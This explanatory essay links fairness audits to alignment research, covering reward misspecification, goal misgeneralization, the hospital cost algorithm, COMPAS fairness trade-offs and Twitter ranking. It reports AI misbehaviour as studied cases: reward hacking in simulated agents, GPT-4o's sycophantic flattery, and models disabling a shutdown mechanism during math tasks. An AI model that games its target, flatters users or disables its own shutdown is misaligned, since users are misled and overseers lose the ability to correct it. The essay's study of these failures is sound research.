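# Bias and toxicity findings as early evidence of AI alignment failures

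## Terms, and four checks for calling a finding early evidence

In 2016 two researchers trained a classifier to recognize criminals from photographs of faces. Critics later suggested that it might have learned to recognize frowns, because the non-criminals in the dataset seemed to be smiling. Similarly, a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies sorted pictures by whether they contained snow, apparently because snow happened to correlate with the right answer, which was enough to score well in training.

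The two classifiers belong to different fields. Fairness research studies how automated decisions and machine-written text treat people. It measures differences between groups (who gets a job interview, whose dialect a content filter deletes) and toxicity, which is roughly how likely people are to find a text abusive. Much of it concerns near-term harm, the damage AI systems already do. Alignment research studies how to get an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. It measures the gap between what a system does and what someone wanted from it, often in games or simulations where no social group appears. Many alignment researchers worry mostly about systems far more capable than today's. Still, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an alignment paper, lists the face classifier and the husky classifier in the same table as two cases of one failure. If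 that is right, some fairness findings are early evidence about a general problem.

### Wrong targets, wrong lessons and missing ability

Suppose a college wants software to identify first-year students who need tutoring. The college can't measure need directly, so it trains the software to predict the hours of tutoring that past students booked. Booked hours are a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the college wants to know.

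In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature come directly from a mismatch between an unobservable quality and the way someone chose to measure it. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) treats proxies as a special case of measuring unobservable qualities, as when past salary is used to measure the quality of an employee.

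In the college's case, suppose students with daytime jobs struggle as much as anyone but rarely book tutoring because the office closes at five. The software will rank them low, and it will do so more reliably as it gets better at predicting bookings. Alignment researchers call this reward misspecification, goal misspecification, or a failure of "outer alignment", meaning that the training target differs from what the designers wanted. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions, but the idea applies to any training target. A health-care algorithm that ranked patients by expected cost instead of medical need is a real example.

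The college starts again with a better target. Tutors interview all 200 first-year students and correctly mark the 40 who need help. All 40 failed the midterm, and nobody else did. By coincidence, those 40 also make up the whole evening section of the introductory course. The rules "flag whoever failed the midterm" and "flag the evening section" both get all 200 students right, so the training score can't distinguish between them, and the software ends up with the evening rule.

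The next year the college changes its timetable. Again 40 of 200 students need help, but only 10 of them are among the 40 in the evening section. The software correctly flags those 10, but it also flags 30 students who don't need help and misses 30 who do. It is right about 140 students, fewer than the 160 it would have been right about if it had flagged nobody.

The change between the two years is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. The link between evening classes and needing help was a spurious correlation, meaning that it held in the training data but not in general. The failure is goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained on a correct target learns a different goal that fits the training data, then competently pursues that goal in new situations. For example, an agent in the video game CoinRun ran to the end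 of the level and ignored the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues put this more exactly. Training selects a function f_θ, where θ stands for the model's adjustable settings, by its score s(f_θ, D_train) on the training data. Trouble is possible whenever two settings θ₁ and θ₂ both score well on D_train but behave differently on the later data, D_test. Which of them training produces depends on the leanings of the learning method and on chance. To count as *goal* misgeneralization, the failure has to meet two further conditions in the new setting:

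- The model is still capable of the intended task, in the sense that a little tuning would get it to do the task well.
- Its behavior does not fit the intended goal and does fit some other one.

Having a "goal" here means only that one can view the behavior as performing some task well. It requires no inner desire or explicit representation of a goal. The tutoring software meets the conditions if its inputs include midterm results and a small amount of retraining would get it to use them. If the college had given it only names and shoe sizes, no retraining would help and its choices would be close to random, so its failure would be a plain lack of ability. *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) makes the same point with a crude chess program that is aimed at winning but loses to mediocre opponents because it is bad at chess.

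Shah and colleagues describe an agent that showed both kinds of failure. Training correctly rewarded the agent for visiting colored spheres in the right order, and it learned to do this by following an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of ability. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still steered skillfully around obstacles, but it kept following the bot and incurring penalties, even though it received those penalties as input. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

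For any given harm, one can ask whether a system with a perfect score on the training target would still have caused it. If so, the target was wrong. If not, the next step is to look for another rule that scored equally well in training and matches what the system did afterwards. If neither tuning nor a different prompt brings out the right behavior, the system probably lacks the ability. More than one answer can apply, since, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, a system can have an imperfect target and also generalize badly from it.

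The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More varied data often corrects a wrong lesson (an evening section with some thriving students in it would have been enough for the college), but more data of the same kind will not fix a bad target. Extra capability helps an incompetent system, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that it can make a system with the wrong goal behave worse, because the system gets better at planning toward that goal.

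### How developers make a language model

A chatbot is trained on several targets in turn, and each can fail in the ways just described. In pretraining, the developer adjusts a neural network to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. The resulting base model continues text the way people write it, including their errors and slurs. In post-training, developers try to make the model helpful and harmless. They usually fine-tune it on selected examples and also ask people to compare several answers to the same question. Because people are slow, developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict these human judgments, then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model's scores are thus a proxy for human approval, which is itself a proxy for a good answer. The *International AI Safety Report*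 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on such feedback taught AI systems to persuade the people judging them more often, although their answers were right no more often than before.

### The four checks

With hindsight it is easy to find an old harm that resembles a new theory. Four checks make the comparison stricter:

1. Order: did the harm finding come before the general result?
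2. Mechanism: is the cause the same in both, or only similar?
3. Generality: has anyone shown the failure where no social group is involved?
4. Uptake: did the later researchers use the earlier finding?

The generality check is needed because biased output has an obvious rival explanation, that the system merely copied the prejudice in its data. That explanation doesn't cover a system that relies on a ruler or a patch of snow, since neither carries prejudice. Unlike the other checks, uptake concerns whether anyone used the finding. A finding can be good evidence even if nobody used it, and the neglect is then evidence about how the research community works, not about AI systems.

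The face classifier does only moderately well. It passes on generality, given the husky classifier and another that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. It barely passes on uptake, since Shah and colleagues used it six years later in an appendix. Order is doubtful because the researchers who built the husky classifier published in 2016, a year before the critique of the face classifier, and had planted the flaw on purpose by choosing only wolf pictures with snow. Mechanism remains open because the critics pointed to a bias that the dataset *may* contain, which provides a good hypothesis about what the classifier had learned but doesn't test it.

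### Why mechanism is the hardest check

Dates and citations are a matter of record. The cause of a behavior usually is not, because several causes can produce the same output.

Shah and colleagues had this difficulty with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model whose post-training was meant to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Post-training may have included so few harmful questions that "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as "give an informative answer unless it does harm", in which case the model learned the wrong lesson. But OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the target was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labelers had disagreed with one another. Shah and colleagues left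 the case unclassified, even though they were specialists and could ask the people who built the system.

A wrong target is often easier to establish than a wrong lesson, since someone can read what the developers trained the system to predict. Finding a wrong lesson takes experiments on the trained model.

Researchers have made more progress on ruling out lack of ability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced the programming model Codex, defines a model as misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell which of the two the user wants. The OpenAI team gave Codex 158 programming problems, preceded by worked examples that contained either correct code or subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, even when an added instruction asked for correct code, and the gap grew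 with model size. Codex could evidently write better code than it did after the buggy examples, so lack of ability was not the explanation. The team considered whether buggy prompts might confuse the model, but thought this unlikely to matter much because its training data was full of poor code. They expected social bias to follow the same pattern, with the model continuing biased code in a similarly biased way, whatever it was capable of.

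Dung applies similar reasoning to racist chatbot output. Inoffensive text is no harder to write than the fluent text these models already produce. More capable models can behave worse because they pick up subtler stereotypes from their data. Small changes to a prompt often improve the answer, so the model must already have had the ability to give a better one. The argument that lack of ability isn't the cause is fairly convincing, but it leaves open whether the fault lay in the training objective or in what the models learned from it.

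Recent work tries to separate the causes by experiment. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built test questions to find out whether a model's false answers come from missing knowledge or from a strong association that overrides what the prompt says, and found evidence that some come from the association. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) addresses a related problem. Further training can damage a model's abilities, and a model that has become worse at recalling facts or resisting a misleading user will score as more misaligned even if its disposition has not changed. Its benchmark therefore flags any model whose capability score falls more than five percentage points below the original model's.

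Alarming behavior can have a mundane cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes ten alarming cases with more benign explanations. In one, models working on math problems disabled a shutdown mechanism. This looked like self-preservation, but it stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the math. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same problem, recommends reading the model's written reasoning for hypotheses, testing them by changing the environment, and trusting a conclusion only when independent experiments agree. Few of the older fairness findings could meet that standard.

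### Ordinary bugs

Many engineers would say that the tutoring software just has a bug and someone should fix it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make that view precise in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They reserve "misalignment" for cases where an AI system *knowingly* causes harm against its developer's intent. If the system does not know, they call it a mistake, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a line that it did not know needed maintenance. They expect testing and other standard safety engineering to handle most mistakes, and leave them out of the paper's scope. They draw the line there because a simple block on destructive actions may be enough for a confused model, while a model that is subverting its overseers will look for a way around the block.

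Others define alignment problems much more broadly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that problems of fairness and bias "are fundamentally alignment problems". LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, finds misalignment in predictive policing software that relies on biased arrest records, and adds that we must ask *for whom* a system is aligned. If the college's finance office had only wanted to keep tutoring costs down, the version trained on booked hours would have suited it very well, but the students with daytime jobs would still have had reason to complain.

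This dispute is partly about terms. "Bug" describes a fault that engineers can find and repair, "misalignment" describes what a system pursues, and a failure can be both. The narrow definition also covers more than it appears to, since a footnote in the 2025 paper extends "knowingly" to cases where a model has learned an "instinctive" bias. Even under that definition, a language model that gives a racially slanted answer when it could have given a fair one may well be misaligned, while a formula that ranks patients or students from a few columns of data probably is not.

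The bug view limits what such a formula can be evidence for. A biased formula can be an early case of wrong targets or wrong lessons, because neither requires the system to know anything. But the formula has no representation of overseers, so it cannot be an early case of a model deceiving them or resisting correction.

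## Audits of deployed systems trained on the wrong target

American health systems run programs for patients with complicated illnesses, offering dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to identify the patients who should get one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, an audit of one of the largest. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, a disparity caused by the tool's training target.

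### The health-care audit

The researchers used a large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The software used a year of insurance claims data (age, sex, diagnoses, medications, and past costs, but not race) to produce a risk score for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for consideration. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

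At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and anemia at the same score. To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

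The manufacturer had trained the software to predict each patient's total medical costs. This was a fairly sensible choice, since sicker people usually cost more and the program was partly meant to save money. The predictions were about equally good for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same score.

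### Perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

As with the tutoring software, better predictions would not have helped. Suppose a clinic has four patients and two places. Ana and Ben live near a hospital and each cost $3,000 per chronic condition. Cora and Dev live far away, miss appointments, and each cost $1,500 per condition. The software predicts every bill to the dollar.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Cost, predicted and actual | Rank by cost | Rank by need |
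|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (near) | 4 | $12,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben (near) | 3 | $9,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Cora (far) | 5 | $7,500 | 3 | 1 |
| Dev (far) | 2 | $3,000 | 4 | 4 |

Ana and Ben get the places, and Cora, who is the sickest, gets nothing. Anyone who checks the software by comparing predicted with actual costs will find no errors. A less accurate model that overestimated Cora's bill by $2,000 would have given her a place, and further training would have removed that lucky mistake. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, call this kind of bias harder to detect than others, and the example suggests this is because the usual test of accuracy uses the same wrong quantity as the training did. The Society of Actuaries, for instance, had compared the ten most widely used risk algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs.

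Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three predictors of their own that differed only in what they had to predict. The table describes the patients each predictor placed in the top 3%. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
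| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the group, and none of the predictors used race as an input. The share was still well below the 46.5% in the simulation, probably in part because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which is information no software has in advance.

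Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of patients enrolled in the program, compared with 18.3% if patients were picked at random within each band of scores.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. That figure may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the new label included health and the improvement was measured in chronic conditions. Still, the excess fell without changes to the inputs or training process, which is strong evidence that the label was the main problem.

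Choosing a better label may not take much data, though someone still has to think of the alternatives and record them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a method called AEquity to the same three labels, and it could identify the least biased one from a sample of 1,024 patients.

### When optimizing an incomplete target destroys value

The hospital software only ranks patients. Alignment researchers worry more about systems that keep acting on the world to raise a score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* when such systems do more harm than good.

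In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a target that includes only J of them, with J < L. The person's utility U(s) in state s increases with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, so eventually the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

Their example is a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because the other two are hard to measure. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system moves resources toward revenue and engagement, the total climbs to 20, with all four attributes at 5. The proxy score at that point is 10 and can go higher,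 so the system keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The proxy is then at its maximum of 14.1, but total utility has fallen to 14.1, below the 16 it started at.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, fully optimizing *any* incomplete target leaves the person's utility at or below any given level u, however low. One condition is that some attribute missing from the target can fall far enough. The other is that, for every u, the set of states that are feasible (C(s) ≤ 0) and have utility of at least u (U(s) ≥ u) is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on each attribute, plus some technical assumptions, are enough to guarantee compactness. If compactness fails, there is at least one incomplete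 target that a robot can pursue without limit while utility keeps returning to a decent level.

The health audit supports only part of this. It confirms that a system can do poorly on what its target leaves out, but it doesn't show that the system made things worse than they were before deployment. Patients in the top 3% by predicted cost had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, about three and a half times what a random draw would give. Ranking by cost was therefore much better than no ranking, but it produced less benefit than ranking by health would have, and it distributed that benefit unfairly.

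The theorem also implies that utility improves if the robot can leave the unmentioned attributes as they are. Utility can improve, too, if a person regularly revises the target, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react. The manufacturer's new label was such a revision, although outsiders had to prompt it.

### More capable systems and flawed rewards

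In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether a more powerful system would do more damage with the same flawed target. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards and trained agents on each, mostly varying the size of the neural network. Some rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the right thing in only part of the environment, and some replaced it with a different quantity, as the health-care software did.

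One traffic reward measured average speed instead of average commuting time. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slightly disturbed traffic, but larger ones learned to park the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down, but it made the average commute much longer because the parked car stayed on the ramp.

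In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell suddenly as behavior changed at some size threshold, so extrapolating from smaller agents would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one, but every detector did poorly on at least one task.

In most of the cases, the system failed even though the proxy had a clear positive correlation with the true reward, as cost does with need in health care. A good correlation across ordinary situations therefore offers little reassurance about a system that searches for unusual ones.

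The other four flawed rewards did not cause this harm. In Riverraid, one rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the ordinary game score rose too. Training on a wrong target is therefore a risk factor, but its effect depends on the details.

The insulin case reverses the error found in the hospital audit, where cost was the wrong stand-in for health. Here the reward was a medical measure of risk, and larger networks lowered that risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the viewpoint of a poorer patient who wants the cheapest treatment overall. Whose viewpoint to take is LaCroix's question of *for whom* a system is aligned, and it can't be settled mathematically.

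Obermeyer and colleagues compared training labels but did not compare more and less capable models. Their audit therefore does not show whether greater capability worsens the effects of training on the wrong target, which is the part of the general result that alignment researchers care about most.

### Rewards that confuse means with ends

In the cases so far, the designer picked a convenient number as the target. A target can also be wrong when a model learns it from people's sincere judgments. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell the difference may learn to reward the means, eating vegetables, instead of the end, being healthy.

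The mathematical example has three states: a common state, an unpleasant intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a large reward M. The agent moves through them in that order, then returns to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, but the agent can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that keeps going round the loop earns an average of about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward gives 5 points for the intermediate state, a twentieth of the prize, because people approve of getting that far. The full loop then earns about 1.03 per step and staying put earns 5, so the agent stays put and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

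In general, the mistake is to learn a reward r̂ that equals (1 − β)r + βV\*, apart from scale and a constant. Here r is the true reward, V\* is the value of a state based on the future rewards it leads to, and β is the degree of confusion between the two. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their example any fixed β above zero produces the worst outcome once M is large enough and ε small enough.

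The confusion arises because people comparing two short clips of behavior take into account what will probably happen next, while a common way of training a reward model assumes that they judge only the rewards already earned within each clip. If the clips are single steps from the same starting point and there is unlimited data, the learned reward is exactly V\* plus a constant. Something like this occurred in an earlier experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stood on the top rung indefinitely.

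The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real systems. The hospital case is also only loosely similar. Both cases involve a wrong target, but the error in the hospital case came from unequal access to care rather than from anyone's anticipation of the future, and medical spending isn't a step on the way to being ill.

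The most ambitious of these results is in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy. They consider a fixed target that scores outcomes regardless of how the system achieved them. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system with such a target tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers specify what they want in impractical detail. Random or simple behavior is safe, and limiting capability by the right amount gives good results. They also remark that most recorded reward hacking, meaning the exploitation of loopholes in a target, has been benign. The hospital software didn't exploit its target in any clever way, but it was used on real patients.

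### Feeds and chatbots

Social media companies can't easily observe whether a post was worth someone's time, so they predict engagement. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited the ranking's results in February 2023 with 806 users. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without having seen the original feed.

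Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement ranking showed tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile toward the other political side (by 0.24). After reading its political tweets, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17). They slightly preferred its tweets overall (by 0.06), but wanted its political tweets less than the chronological feed's (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increased time on the platform, but time spent is close to the engagement proxy that the ranking optimized.

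Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person had said they wanted to see more like them. Anger and hostility fell, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Stated preferences are evidently an imperfect target too. A variant that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem.

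The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and twenty tweets are a small pool to choose from. The audit also measured only immediate reactions. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over up to three months, so it is uncertain whether the harm lasts.

The thumbs-up button gives chatbot developers a similar signal. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it strikingly sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

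According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had looked good individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published earlier that week, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

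Before launch, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company launched the model because of the positive user feedback, and later called this the wrong decision. Its user trials relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in them. The actuaries had made much the same mistake when they judged cost predictors by how well they predicted cost.

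The chatbot case helps test whether the fault is general, because flattery can harm users of any group. OpenAI also deployed GPT-4o with this fault even though its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time.

### What an audit can establish about cause

Most auditors work from outside, sending a system chosen inputs and measuring differences in its outputs. Without the training data and the objective, they have to guess why the outputs differ. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the objective and the patients' later health. This access let them test their explanation by training new predictors that differed only in the label. If the type of model or the absence of race from the inputs had been the main cause, changing the label would not have made such a difference.

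The study's data could not show why Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients. Possible reasons include transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. These causes would need different remedies outside the software. The study also relied on the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care. If that is false, a count of chronic conditions is also a flawed target, though very likely a better one than cost.

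Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for the same person, which separates the effect of the ranking from that person's choice of accounts to follow, at least in the short run. They couldn't retrain Twitter's system on a different target. OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4o without the thumbs-up reward, but in its account it describes no such test and calls its explanation an "early assessment". User feedback plausibly played a role in that episode, and OpenAI was in a good position to know, but the evidence is much weaker than in the hospital case.

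### Discovery or confirmation

The idea of a wrong target is older than the hospital audit. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described systems whose objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", a description that fits the cost label exactly. One of the paper's five research problems was reward hacking, illustrated by a cleaning robot that earns its reward for a tidy office by switching off its own vision. Two years later, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* defined an AI as misaligned whenever the reward that guides its choices differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Researchers had already met the problem in practice in 1998, when an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving toward its destination and learned to ride in circles around it.

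The medical finding was not new either. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that less money goes to Black patients than to white patients with the same needs. The audit therefore came too late to count as the discovery of the general problem, though it came before the proofs by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and the experiments by Pan and colleagues.

The hospital software is better described as an early, large confirmation of the problem in real use. It also added a case that differed from reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues had defined as a "clever" solution that satisfies the letter of the objective. The software predicted costs, as its makers intended, and this respectable choice of label was enough to cause harm on a national scale. It looked accurate by the industry's own standard, whereas readers who knew only the examples of cleaning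 robots and bicycles might have expected a wrong target to produce bizarre behavior.

The hospital audit and alignment research rarely cite each other. The hospital article's 45 references include no alignment research. Pan and colleagues do not cite the audit, and neither do Marklund and colleagues in their paper on means and ends. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) also omits the audit from its brief history of reward hacking, which goes from Amodei and colleagues to formal definitions, text-based games and laboratory tests of language models. Amodei and colleagues had mentioned fairness as a separate concern that they supported but would not discuss.

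Social media is an exception, because alignment researchers helped to produce the evidence of near-term harm instead of learning about it afterwards. The Twitter audit received funding from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the alignment group where Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wrote their proof. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat recommendation systems as perhaps the clearest demonstration of the problem they study, and Pan and colleagues open their paper with YouTube's use of watch time.

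## Proofs that fairness criteria conflict

Obermeyer and colleagues could improve the hospital software by replacing cost with a better target. Three years earlier, researchers had studied a dispute about court software that no realistic change could resolve, because the two sides had reasonable but incompatible standards of fairness.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its scores, from 1 to 10, are based on 137 questions, none about race. In May 2016, *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The reporters had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and had checked court and jail records for new arrests in the two years after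 scoring.

The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. A "higher" score is 5 or more, and "reoffended" means a new arrest within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

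Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants had received a higher score (the false positive rate). Among people who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants had received a low score (the false negative rate). Both differences favored White defendants.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It pointed out that a higher score meant about the same thing for both groups, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with a higher score reoffended. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, the criminal justice researchers Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel found similar agreement at each risk level. In the high-risk category, for example, 75% of Black defendants and 73% of White defendants reoffended.

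All these figures are compatible because ProPublica grouped people by whether they later reoffended and looked at their scores, while Northpointe grouped them by score and looked at how many later reoffended. A judge reading a score mostly needs Northpointe's figure, though a defendant who isn't going to reoffend has more reason to care about ProPublica's.

### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap in error rates follows from a short equation:

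FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people (those given a higher score) who reoffend. The equation follows from these definitions. The tool correctly flags a fraction p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the fraction of the group wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share of people who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

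Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both. In one group the base rate is 50%. The tool flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders, and since these make up 60% of its flags, it must also flag 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, or 40%. In the other group the base rate is 25%. The tool flags 150 of the 250 reoffenders and wrongly flags 100 of the 750 others, or about 13%. Someone who wants equal false positive rates has to let the PPV or the FNR differ.

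In Broward County, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the White one while keeping the positive predictive value (PPV) equal for both groups would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. A less drastic option is to use a different cutoff for each group and accept unequal PPVs. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. The PPV rose to 69% for Black defendants and stayed at 59% for White defendants. But the same score would then have different consequences for Black and White defendants.

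Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, also began by hoping to repair COMPAS. "We thought, can we fix it?" he told ProPublica. The result was a more general proof. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores that are probabilities and set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% reoffend.
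- Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" proves that a scoring method can meet calibration and both balance conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. To see why, let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, the share of the group that reoffends, so (1 − p)x + py = p. With base rates of 50% and 25%, this gives x + y = 1 and 3x + y = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

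A score can approximately meet the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. COMPAS was far from perfect. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, it ranked the reoffender higher about 64% of the time. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a human judge would not avoid the conflict.

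### Whether the original reporting misled readers

Flores and colleagues accused ProPublica of mistaking a difference between groups for a fault in the test. They argued that unequal rearrest rates reflect the behavior of defendants and of the criminal justice system, "not assessment bias".

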